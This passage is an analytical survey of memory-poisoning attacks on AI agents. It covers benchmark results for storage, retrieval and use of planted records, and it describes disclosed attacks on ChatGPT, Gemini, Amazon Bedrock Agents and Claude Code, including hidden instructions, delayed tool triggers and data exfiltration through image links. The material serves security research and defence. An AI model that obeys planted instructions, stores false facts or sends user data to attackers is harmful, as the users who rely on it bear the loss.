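An attacker therefore needs to guess only the subject of a future request, not its wording. The need for relevance limits how many tasks one record can affect, but this may not hinder the attacker much. For example, a false account number can do harm only during a payment, which is also when the service is most likely to retrieve it.

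Some designs load memories without a search, which removes the retrieval barrier. ChatGPT, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe it, places every saved memory in the context window. Of the two agent programs tested with MPBench, HERMES loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Planted records changed later behaviour far more often in HERMES than in OpenClaw. A large store of harmless memories makes planted records less likely to be retrieved, because they compete with more records. When *MemoryDojo* filled the memory with about fifty ordinary conversations beforehand, retrieval of planted text fell in all five systems.

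### Facts and skills

An agent reasons about a stored fact but follows a stored skill as instructions. If the manufacturer's agent holds a false account number for one supplier, only that supplier's payments are at risk, and the agent may notice that the number conflicts with the supplier file. If it has instead learned a procedure for paying invoices that includes taking the account number from the latest email, the procedure applies to every supplier, and an agent that follows it correctly never opens the supplier file.

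*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* gives further reasons to regard skills as the more dangerous target. HERMES can build a skill from a record of everything it did during a task, including any step an attacker introduced, and it saves the skill without inspection. The agent may then load the skill for any task that matches its description. If the agent also refines its skills, it treats steps that ran without an error as validated, so a harmful step that causes no error survives each revision, and later steps may come to depend on it.

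This argument is about how much damage one successful attack could do. MPBench did not compare the damage from skills with the damage from facts, and it could test skill creation only in HERMES. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that planting false facts succeeded about twice as often as redirecting an agent's actions, so attacks on actions do not generally succeed more often. Attempts to change the agent's preferences or decision criteria rarely worked.

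### How planted content renews itself

*Zombie Agents* describes how an attack can persist even though a simple memory discards its oldest text and a larger, searchable one buries a planted record under newer ones. An agent that follows planted instructions may return to the attacker's page, read it again and store another copy of its content. In a simple memory, the new copy replaces the one about to be discarded. In a searchable memory, the copies accumulate and take up more of the search results.

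Planted content can be renewed in memory without another visit to the page. If the agent pays the false account in the February session, the memory writer may save the payment as a new record. Deleting January's note would leave that record in place.

*MemoryDojo* distinguishes persistence, when a session retrieves the original planted record, from propagation, when it retrieves a later record that also carries the planted content. The benchmark did not give retrieved memories to the memory writer, so the writer could not copy old records into new ones. Any new copy had to come from what the agent said or did, or from the memory system's own processing. Propagation still occurred in all five systems tested. Sessions usually retrieved the new copies together with the original, and agents followed the planted text more often in runs with more propagation. An agent may treat several agreeing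 records as an established practice, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

Renewal slowed the decay but did not stop it. Over sequences of up to 60 sessions with mixed task types, the influence of planted text declined in four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, which keeps a core section of memory in the context window in every session.

Skills can pass on harmful content in a similar way, because an agent may learn a new skill from tasks it performed with an old one. In an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of an agent's lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it.

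### Is this only prompt injection with a delay?

Memory poisoning through content the agent reads has the same root cause as indirect prompt injection, which is that the model fails to separate instructions from information. The hostile text also arrives the same way, through web pages, emails and tool results. Xie and colleagues therefore treat persistence as a second dimension of prompt injection, not as a separate category. An injection can come from a user or from outside content, and either kind can end with the session or survive it.

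Planted content that survives in an agent's memory has been compared to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. The attacker submits harmful code, for instance in a comment, the site saves it, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page. The attacker doesn't need to be present or know who the victim will be.

Their experiments reproduce this separation in 486 test cases covering online shopping, travel and finance. After the hostile session, they discarded the conversation, kept only the stored state, and gave the agent a clean request in a new session. The agent still did what the attacker wanted in about four in ten cases. The stored state included files and application data as well as memories, so clearing the memory store alone would not have prevented every case.

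*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* goes further and calls memory poisoning fundamentally different from prompt injection. Its main reason is that weak-signal content contains no command to detect. The best of the four prompt-injection detectors it tested caught weak-signal attacks at about half the rate of strong-signal ones. But false information can mislead an agent without entering its memory, as when the January payment went astray because the agent believed an email it had just read. The lack of a command therefore distinguishes false claims from injected instructions, whether or not the agent stores them.

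Storage does change the evidence available when the agent acts. In January, the sender's address and the unusual request were in the context window, and a more careful model might have questioned them. In February, the agent had only a short note about the supplier's preference, without the details that had given grounds for suspicion, so a better model would help less.

Delay adds obstacles for the attacker, since the memory writer must keep the planted text and the system must later retrieve it over other stored text. In all five systems in *MemoryDojo*, ordinary planted text affected the session in which it arrived more often than it affected the average later task. When the researchers refined the text for the particular memory system, it affected the average later task more often, again in all five.

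The claim is therefore right about the cause but misleading about the remedy. A new model that ignored every instruction hidden in an email would store fewer false records, but it would still have the manufacturer's existing note about the new bank account, which contains no instruction and looks like any other supplier preference.

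## How often does memory poisoning succeed in tests?

Published success rates for memory poisoning range from 0% to nearly 100%. The highest figures usually cover only one stage of an attack, most often storage. Rates for a whole attack are lower and vary with the model, the software around it, the later request and the amount of other material in memory.

### Six models and 700 documents

The most detailed figures for each stage come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who paired 700 ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings, code and emails, with false memories for an agent to store. In 500 pairs, the false memory described the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances. In the other 200, it described a way of working that would lead an agent to do harm, such as sending private data to an outsider. The researchers developed one reusable attack text on other models, then used it against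 six: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each model saved memories through a tool in one set of tests, and a separate memory writer saved them in another.

The retrieval and use tests took place in a new session without the document. The researchers put the planted memories into the store next to harmless ones, even if the model had not saved them. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory. The table shows results for the 200 action memories when the model had a memory tool and the new request was related.

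| Model | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Product of the three | Rate when the same memories went through all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% | none given |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% | 3% |

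For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the product is 0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 67%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. Most of the difference comes from the write stage. If Sonnet had stored as many planted memories as DeepSeek did, its product would have been about 50%.

The last column checks these products against a separate analysis, which counted an attack as successful only if the same planted memory passed all three stages. For four of the five models in that analysis, the product is within five points of the result. For GPT-5.4 it is 16 points too high, mainly because the write rate was about 80% in the separate analysis and 97% in the main test. Sonnet's 3% represents three successes in 100 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. DeepSeek's 67% has no such check, and the GPT-5.4 case shows that the product can differ substantially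 from the measured rate.

Sonnet's low figure applies only to action memories. Sonnet stored 64% of the false memories about the user, and 52% of these attacks succeeded from start to finish when the later request was related. Across the five models, the equivalent figures ranged from 41% to 74%.

These figures for user memories depend on what counts as use. A judge model rated the memory's influence on each conversation from 1 (none) to 4, and any rating above 1 counted as use. GPT-5.4 showed some influence in 21% of conversations and strong influence in 16%. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 45.5% and 38%. The judge agreed substantially with human raters on these conversations, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. On agent actions, it matched the human verdict in 97.5% of cases, partly because it is easier to see whether an agent performed or attempted an action.

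When a separate model chose which memories to load, 0% to 5% of attacks on agent actions succeeded if the later request was unrelated to the planted memory. A similarity search offered much less protection because it returned the planted action memory for every unrelated request, perhaps because instructions to an agent resemble each other even when their subjects differ. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that 10% to 28% of such attacks would succeed with this search against the models other than Sonnet. The upper end is uncertain because Gemini's 28% relies on a use rate from only 12 cases. When the researchers placed every memory in the context window, 7% to 11% of these attacks succeeded against the same models.

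### What a write rate depends on

A model's write rate also depends on the software around it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested three models on 100 pairs in set-ups modelled on those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which differed in the system prompt, the memory tool and the way the document appeared. GPT-5.5 stored 97% of the planted memories in the OpenAI-style set-up, 3% in the Anthropic-style one and 1% in the Google-style one. Anthropic's Sonnet stored 77% in the OpenAI-style set-up and 36% in the Anthropic-style one.

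Claude's resistance therefore comes partly from Anthropic's set-up. The model also seems to contribute, because Sonnet still stored less than Gemini when both ran in the OpenAI-style set-up. The imitated set-ups relied partly on leaked or reconstructed system prompts. Changing the set-up alone moved GPT-5.5 from 97% to 1%, so an error in a reconstructed prompt could change a headline figure considerably.

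The choice of attack matters just as much. An earlier technique that hid the false memory in a fabricated user review stored only 3% of action memories with GPT-5.4, while the new text stored 97%. When the researchers tried twenty versions of their own text on 30 cases, GPT-5.4's write rate ranged from 0% to 100%. A low rate therefore shows that a model resisted one particular text, and a different text might succeed much more often.

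Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked on the same model in their own tests, because they wanted to know whether their imitation of each product was accurate. A perfect imitation would give a result close to 25 out of 25, so these figures are not success rates, and Claude's result is compatible with a write rate of 6.5% for action memories. In some of the Gemini failures, the assistant reported saving a memory, but none appeared. The live tests covered only storage, so they provide no evidence about retrieval or use in these products.

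### One planted text and a long run of tasks

An agent that works for months faces many later requests. MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows a single planted text through each of 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, with each task in a fresh session. The text usually arrives during the first task. The attacker's goals are easy to recognise, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account or a recommendation for a particular hotel.

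In 93 of the sequences, every task involved the same kind of work, such as banking or travel. Another 31 mixed four kinds, and the last 31 repeated the mixed sequences with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory. The table shows later-task reach for an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna. This is the share of tasks after the planting in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | What a later session receives | One kind of work, plain text | One kind of work, optimised text | Mixed work | Mixed work with about 50 earlier conversations |
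|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes that keep much of each session's text | 21.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | Short facts about how things are related | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | A core section that is always in view, plus search results | 15.3% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracted from each session | 7.9% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts, plus the original sessions linked to them | 20.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

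The highest reach was 21% with plain text and 46% with optimised text, and it fell to 0–5% once the memory was full of other conversations. The full memory explains only part of that fall. Letta's reach had already dropped from 46% to 14% when the tasks became more varied, because most of them no longer matched the attacker's goal. The last two columns give a fair comparison for the effect of the earlier conversations, with reach falling from 3–14% to 0–5%.

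Later-task reach is the share of later tasks in which the system retrieved the planted text, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which the agent then acted on it. This gives 0.898 × 0.234 = 0.210 for plain text in A-MEM and 0.334 × 0.232 = 0.078 for Graphiti. In four of the five systems, the agent acted on the text in nearly a quarter of the tasks in which it was retrieved, so most of the difference between those systems came from retrieval. Mem0 was the exception, at 14%.

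Attack success depends on what each system stores and returns. A-MEM keeps notes that can include large parts of a session, so retrieving them tends to return planted text too. Memora can retrieve a harmless fact and attach the whole session it came from, including any hostile text. Graphiti also stores whole sessions but returns only facts about relations. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the planted text word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. Mem0 stored the plain text in only 61% of runs, compared with at least 98% for the others, probably because its extraction step discards detail.

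These differences can't be attributed to the design of the store alone, because Yang and colleagues used each system's own retrieval settings, such as five notes in A-MEM and twenty results in Mem0. The storage and retrieval figures are also based on a lenient standard for attack success, because the model that judged them counted fragments of the planted text. The reach figures are more reliable, since three of the four attack goals required a specific tool call.

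To optimise the text, the researchers gave a language model a description of the memory system and had it revise the text over several rounds. The model tested each version on separate practice tasks and learned at which stage the attempts had failed. In A-MEM and Letta, optimisation mainly made the agent more likely to act on the text. In tasks where the text was retrieved, Letta's agent acted on the plain version 24% of the time and on the optimised version 64% of the time. In Mem0, the write rate also rose, from 61% to 77%.

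Letta's results varied the most. Planted text that gets into its core section can affect nearly any task. With optimised text, the attacker failed throughout about half of the runs and succeeded in most later tasks in the other half. When the researchers planted the text halfway through a sequence instead of at the start, Letta's reach fell from 46% to 7%, and with the earlier conversations in place it fell to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core section. Mem0's reach was slightly higher when the text was planted halfway through (25%) than at the start (21%).

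The results also varied by model when the researchers ran the texts optimised for GPT-5.6-Luna against three other models. The highest reach of any combination was 49%, for GPT-5.4-mini with Memora, while the same model with Graphiti had a reach of 0.3%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the planted text in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15%. The ranking of memory systems by reach differed between models, though Graphiti was lowest with all four.

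An attack that affects few tasks can still make many agents do the wrong thing at least once. In Memora with the earlier conversations in place, only 5% of later tasks went wrong, but 45% of runs contained at least one success for the attacker. If successes had been independent from task to task, about 59% of runs of those lengths would have contained at least one. The observed figure is lower because successes clustered in the same runs, as one would expect with the repeated invoice payments.

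### Agents that save more

MPBench shows how much the agent program can matter when the model stays the same. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, researchers ran its 3,240 attack cases against two programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, they checked whether the malicious record had been stored in memory, then opened a new session with a request on a related subject. The first measure is the share of attacks that stored a record. The second is the share of stored records that were reflected in the agent's later behaviour, so it covers both retrieval and use. Multiplying the two gives the end-to-end rate.

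| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored, then acted on | OpenClaw: end to end | HERMES: stored, then acted on | HERMES: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | 18%, 44% | 8% | 43%, 86% | 37% |
| Conditional command insertion | 68%, 14% | 9% | 76%, 93% | 70% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45%, 11% | 5% | 85%, 70% | 59% |
| Fact injection | 8%, 6% | 0.5% | 65%, 42% | 27% |
| False precedent insertion | 32%, 12% | 4% | 73%, 35% | 26% |
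| Skill-procedure insertion | not applicable | not applicable | 58%, 62% | 36% |

Averaged over the attack classes, the end-to-end success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The paper also reports averages over both agents of 50% for storage and 41% for later behaviour. Multiplying these gives about 21%, which is far from either agent's end-to-end rate.

MPBench suggests that the supplier's false email, a case of fact injection, would rarely work on OpenClaw, where the end-to-end success rate was one in 200, but would work about one time in four on HERMES. HERMES has a looser policy for saving information and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, so hostile content can trigger a write more easily. Unlike OpenClaw, it also loads saved memory automatically, which helps explain why stored records changed its later behaviour more often.

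The test probably differs from a real deployment in ways that could raise or lower the rates. In the cases involving email, Slack and web pages, a real agent would have fetched the hostile content with a tool, but the test placed it next to the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted, which may have made the agents more careful. However, every later request was on a related subject, which favours the attacker. Both programs also used the same model, so the test did not measure how a more resistant model would have behaved.

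Agents that save nearly everything they receive almost always store planted content. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied personal assistants that process incoming email and calendar invitations without waiting for the user, so an attacker only has to send a message. In their example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the assistants stored the planted content in about 98% of attempts, and it later affected their behaviour in about 60%. Because almost every attempt led to storage, the overall success rate is close to 60% whether that figure is a share of all attempts or only of those where the content was stored.

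Sonnet's 6.5% and the assistants' 98% come from systems that write memories differently. In *Hidden in Memory*, the model decided whether a document gave it reason to save something about the user. Many of the designs that Torres and colleagues have in mind routinely turn each incoming message into a memory, so the model has less opportunity to refuse. In such a system, the attack can fail only at retrieval or use.

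### Which attackers are realistic?

Researchers disagree about which of these conditions resemble real attacks. Torres and colleagues call the attackers in AgentPoison and MINJA impractical, because AgentPoison's attacker can write directly to the memory store and MINJA's can talk to the victim's agent. They say talking to someone's agent would require that person's credentials. They also object to *Zombie Agents* because they say it needs an agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would defeat such an attack.

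The objection to MINJA is sound for a personal assistant with its own memory. It is weaker for an assistant that a team shares, because a colleague has legitimate access and may have a motive to mislead it. Whether MINJA's conditions are realistic therefore depends on how common shared memory becomes, and the earlier argument of Wang and colleagues suggests it will become more common. MPBench does not settle the question because it treats shared memory as a separate, stronger threat.

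Pulipaka and colleagues test a more limited attacker, who controls one document, cannot see the model, the prompt or the memory store, and has only one attempt. They refined the attack text on models other than the six they tested, so its high success rates show that an attack can transfer to systems its author has never tried. Sonnet 4.6 refused most of the action memories, even though the researchers had used its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help select the final text.

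The attacker in MemoryDojo knows more, because optimising the texts requires a description of how a particular memory system writes, stores and retrieves, as well as repeated trials against that system. This is a reasonable assumption for the benchmark's five systems, since all are open source and anyone can install them. An attacker who targets a closed hosted service would have to work out its design from outside, perhaps by opening an account and experimenting. The plain-text results, with a reach of 8% to 21%, are a better guide to what someone without that preparation could achieve in an agent that does one kind of work.

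Some of the assumptions favour the defender instead. All four studies focus on a single planted item, while a real attacker could send many emails or publish many pages. Pulipaka and colleagues note that repeated exposure might raise the success rate or make the effect last longer. An attacker could also adjust the text after each failure, if some sign of it is visible from outside.

Several other features of the tests favour the attacker. The later requests in *Hidden in Memory* and MPBench were often written to match the planted memory, whereas a real user may never raise the subject. Most of the MemoryDojo runs began with an empty memory, unlike that of an assistant that has worked for someone for a year. The simulated tasks also had no supervisor, bank or accounts department that might have noticed a wrong payment, so even when the agent did what the attacker wanted, the test does not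 show that the attacker would have profited.

### From a success rate to a number of incidents

In all of these studies, the researchers planted the hostile content themselves, so the studies don't measure how often agents encounter such content, only what happens once they do. If a company's agent reads 20,000 emails a year and one in 10,000 contains planted text written for that kind of agent, it faces two attempts a year. At a success rate of 4%, the company would expect one successful attack about every twelve years, and at 67% it would expect more than one a year.

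The share of one in 10,000 is invented, and it affects the result as much as the success rate does. If it were ten times higher, both companies would have ten times as many successful attacks. The share is also likely to rise with the success rate, since attackers have more reason to target agents that are easy to poison.

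## Has memory poisoning been found in deployed products?

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers demonstrated memory poisoning in ChatGPT, Gemini, a chatbot built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, and Claude Code by planting memories in their own tests. The main evidence of its use outside research comes from Microsoft, which found 31 companies trying to make people's assistants remember those companies favourably.

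### ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it. His May 2024 post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three ways for a stranger's text to reach the memory tool. When he referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each item listed there as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. But when ChatGPT read his web page, it refused to use the memory tool, and he got past the refusal only a few times. He concluded that the model itself was refusing, because a software rule that disabled the tool after browsing would have stopped every attempt.

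One hostile document could add dozens of memories or delete all the existing ones. ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice, which an attentive user could click to see the change. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. He disagreed because outside text could alter a user's stored profile and affect all later conversations.

Rehberger made the attack more serious by combining planted memories with an older flaw. An attacker could make ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server and put text from the conversation into the image's address, so that loading the image delivered the text. OpenAI had added a check against this in December 2023, but only its web application enforced it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger used a web page to store an instruction that made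 ChatGPT's macOS app load such an image, which could be invisible, in every later conversation. After one visit to the page, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer.

Rehberger reported the full attack in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app that September. The fix blocked the route used to send the data out, but a website could still write to the memory, as Embrace The Red reported at the time. Live tests by Pulipaka and colleagues showed that poisoned memories could still be stored in 2026.

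The security company Tenable found another way to write to the same memory. ChatGPT left web browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how the company's researchers got around this separation by having SearchGPT include instructions in the text it returned, which ChatGPT then followed. The instructions could store memories that later caused ChatGPT to leak the user's other memories. An attacker could do this through the comment section of a popular news site or blog.

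Tenable sent OpenAI the details on 30 December 2024 and asked for a status update six times between January and March 2025. Tenable's advisory lists no fix. The company's *HackedGPT* (2025) later described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including persistence. OpenAI had fixed some of them in GPT-5 but not others, according to TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws*.

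### Gemini in 2025

Google had a stronger barrier, since Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. In February 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* showed how to get past it by waiting for the user's next message. Rehberger uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked for a summary. The instructions made Gemini add a condition to its summary that an ordinary reply such as "yes" would make it save certain facts. When he replied, Gemini treated saving them as his own request and stored a false nickname, a false age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. It gave the false age when he later asked how old he was. MPBench's class of conditional command insertion covers this kind of attack.

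Google judged the risk to be low in both likelihood and impact. The attack does require the user to open a hostile document and keep talking, and Gemini showed a notice with a link to the saved information. Rehberger accepted that success might be rare but argued that the harm to an individual could still be significant. He had reported the memory attack in December 2024 and the underlying technique more than a year earlier. It was unclear from the ticket whether Google's product team would fix the problem.

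Techzine reported a similar pattern in Google's response to one of Rehberger's earlier attacks on Gemini. Google restricted the links through which data could leak but took no further steps against the injection itself. Blocking leaks protects users against spyware like that in the macOS app, but not against false information, such as a wrong bank account, which can do harm without any data leaving.

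### Amazon Bedrock Agents

The consumer assistants stored planted text by calling a memory tool, but in the next case a separate summariser wrote the memory after the conversation had ended. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes a travel chatbot that researchers built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a different service from the Bedrock Managed Agents of 2026. The chatbot could book trips and read websites. The researchers kept AWS's default prompts and gave each user an isolated memory, but they left off Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's optional filter for hostile prompts.

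At the end of each session, Bedrock Agents gives a language model the transcript, including any web pages the agent fetched, and asks it to summarize the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The service then places this summary among the system instructions of later sessions, where it can outweigh what the user says. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

In the test, the victim asked the chatbot to read a guide to national parks. The page also contained invisible text aimed at the summariser, formatted to look like part of the summariser's own instructions rather than the transcript. The chatbot's reply looked normal because the hidden text had nothing to do with the question. However, the summary listed the attacker's instructions under an invented topic alongside the real topics. When the victim returned days later to book a flight, the chatbot made the booking and also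 sent the details to the attacker's server, using its tool for reading web pages.

Unit 42 said the attack was an example of the unsolved problem of prompt injection, not a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon welcomed the research and advised customers to turn on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks, which it said would easily reduce the risk. Unit 42 agreed that AWS's built-in protections could mitigate this attack, but its report doesn't include a test with them turned on. This kind of filter looks for signs of an attack, so it would probably be less effective against a plain false statement.

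In April 2026, Unit 42 found another problem with default settings, in the starter toolkit for AWS's newer platform, AgentCore. According to SecureW2's summary, *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the permissions the toolkit created automatically let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same AWS account. AWS responded that nobody should use those permissions in production.

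### Companies that ask to be remembered

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which can be a link that opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were adding requests to these prompts for the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or favour them in future conversations. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and compares it to adware, because it keeps promoting a brand to people who never clearly agreed to it.

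Microsoft researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They identified 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. Every prompt included a request for a lasting effect. The most aggressive contained instructions to store whole passages of marketing copy, with product features and selling points. One prompt promoted a web domain easily confused with a well-known site, and another came from a security vendor.

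Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers. It traced the practice to freely available tools, including CiteMET, a software package with ready-made code for such buttons, and plugins that add them to a website. The makers advertise these tools as a way to gain a presence in AI memory and increase the chance of being cited in later answers. A company can therefore try the practice without knowing how memory systems work.

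The method differs from Rehberger's and Unit 42's in how the text reaches the model. In their tests, the instructions arrived inside a document or web page that the user had asked about, so a service could in principle treat them as untrusted. Clicking one of these links puts the instructions in the user's own message box, and the assistant has no obvious reason to doubt that the user wrote them. One safeguard that Microsoft lists for its own products separates user instructions from external content. It would not obviously catch this case, but a filter for known attack patterns might. The user might also notice, because hovering over the button shows the full link and the assistant's input field shows the prompt.

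Little is known about what happened after the clicks. Microsoft says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, as their memory features and protections changed. It found attempts, but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request, how often they later retrieved it or how many answers changed as a result. The write, retrieval and use rates from laboratory tests are not a substitute, because those experiments mostly planted text in documents and tool results, not in the user's own message.

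Microsoft did show that the first stage can work. It created a link for a fictional website, clicked it, and found the site listed as a trusted source among the assistant's saved memories. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. This suggests that some attempts on Copilot once succeeded and that later protections stopped them.

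The counts are also a poor measure of how common the practice is. They cover distinct prompts, so a prompt counts once whether it was sent to ten people or a million. The researchers looked at links in email, but the buttons are mainly on web pages, so they probably missed many companies. They also do not report how many links they examined, so readers cannot work out from the counts how often an agent encounters planted text.

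Even a mild request could matter if an assistant stores it. "This site is a trusted source on finance" resembles an ordinary preference, and a memory system would tend to retrieve it because it is relevant to many later questions about money. Microsoft adds that many of these sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that trusts the site might also trust what strangers post there, and the attackers Tenable describes would place their instructions in such posts.

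Microsoft recommends that users check their saved memories and delete entries they did not create. It also gives security teams searches for links to an assistant that contain words such as "remember" or "citation". Those searches can show that an employee received or clicked a link, but only the assistant's memory shows whether it stored anything. They would also match harmless prompts, such as a request for a summary with citations.

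### Claude Code

Cisco's security researchers attacked the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more directly, in an attack they named MemoryTrap. It had recently been disclosed and was already fixed by April 2026, according to Help Net Security's interview with one of the researchers, Idan Habler. Claude Code keeps its memory in files on the user's computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, so the model treated them as high-authority instructions.

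The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the project's packages, and the user approved. Installing a package can run a script written by its author, and this one overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The script also changed Claude Code's settings so that another command ran before every prompt and added its output to the context window. Finally, it turned automatic memory back on each time the user started Claude Code, in case they had disabled it.

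Cisco researchers first added a harmless instruction to Claude Code's memory, telling it to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and it did so each time. They then stored false security rules and asked where to keep a secret key. The agent recommended putting the key directly in the shared source code, gave no warning, and offered to create the files.

Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer enter the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it treats a machine's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. By that reasoning, such a script's ability to edit memory and settings is intended behaviour, and the change only lowers the authority of what the script writes. Habler, in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, called the change the right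 fix for the path his team had found.

Anthropic's position has some force, because an attacker who can run a script on a developer's computer can already steal files or alter code without using the agent's memory. But poisoning the memory lets the attacker keep influencing the developer's work after the original package is gone, through advice that seems to come from a trusted tool. The case is weaker evidence about hosted runtimes, because the script wrote directly to files on the user's own machine, without having to manipulate the component that writes memories. A hosted agent that installs packages could have a similar problem if the installed code could write to its memory files.

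Habler said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a single poisoned memory might spread through a whole system of users and agents. MemoryTrap showed persistence only across one user's sessions and projects, so spread between users remains a prediction in that case, although shared memory makes it plausible.

### Evidence of use by criminals

In the ChatGPT, Gemini, Bedrock and Claude Code cases, the researchers wrote the hostile content and also acted as the victim. These tests show that an attack was possible in a particular version of a product, but not that a criminal has used it. None of the reports identifies a customer who lost money or data through a poisoned memory. The companies in the Microsoft case were outsiders who targeted real users, but their aim was promotion.

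Press coverage later in 2026 still relied on demonstrations. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page leads an assistant to recommend a fake travel agency a month later. The article lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot as products in which researchers had demonstrated memory poisoning, but it cites no cases of actual fraud. It also notes that there is little research on how well such attacks work in realistic deployments. On 3 November, O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) still presented the technique as something researchers were warning companies about.

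The lack of a confirmed criminal case is weak evidence that there have been none. A planted memory may take effect weeks after the user read the page that caused it, when the user has little reason to connect the two. The victim might report a payment to the wrong account as ordinary invoice fraud. Outside investigators usually can't inspect the memory stores, which is one reason to look for suspicious links in email instead.

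Criminal cases may also be rarer than the demonstrations suggest, because someone who can trick an agent into making a payment today has no need to wait for a later session. Poisoned memory is most useful to attackers who want a small effect many times, as advertisers do. The published evidence fits this pattern, though most of it comes from security companies that sell products against the threat.

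Providers could answer part of this question by searching saved memories. Microsoft runs Copilot and had the wording of the 50 prompts, so it could in principle have counted the saved memories that matched them, if its privacy rules allowed the search, but it published no such count.

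## How can one customer's stored state reach another customer?

In most of the attacks described so far, the victim's own agent read the planted text and saved it. Stored state can also pass directly between customers when a service gives one customer's agent records that belong to another. Someone with write access to a stranger's memories can then plant a false bank account without needing a memory writer to accept it. Such failures predate long-term memory. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

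### How isolation is meant to work

Isolation combines separate computing environments, labels on stored records and a check on who is asking.

Separate environments, such as the one AgentCore dedicates to each user interaction, prevent one session from accessing another's files and running programs. They don't isolate long-term memory, which is kept in a store that many sessions can access.

Namespaces separate customers' stored memories. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0, one of the open-source memory systems in MemoryDojo. All three tie each memory to an identifier and enforce the boundary when they retrieve records. ChatGPT and Claude use the customer's account as the identifier, while Mem0 uses four labels, for the user, the agent, the session and the application. Mem0 keeps everyone's records in the same physical databases, so it separates users by a condition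 in each query, which works only if every query carries the right condition.

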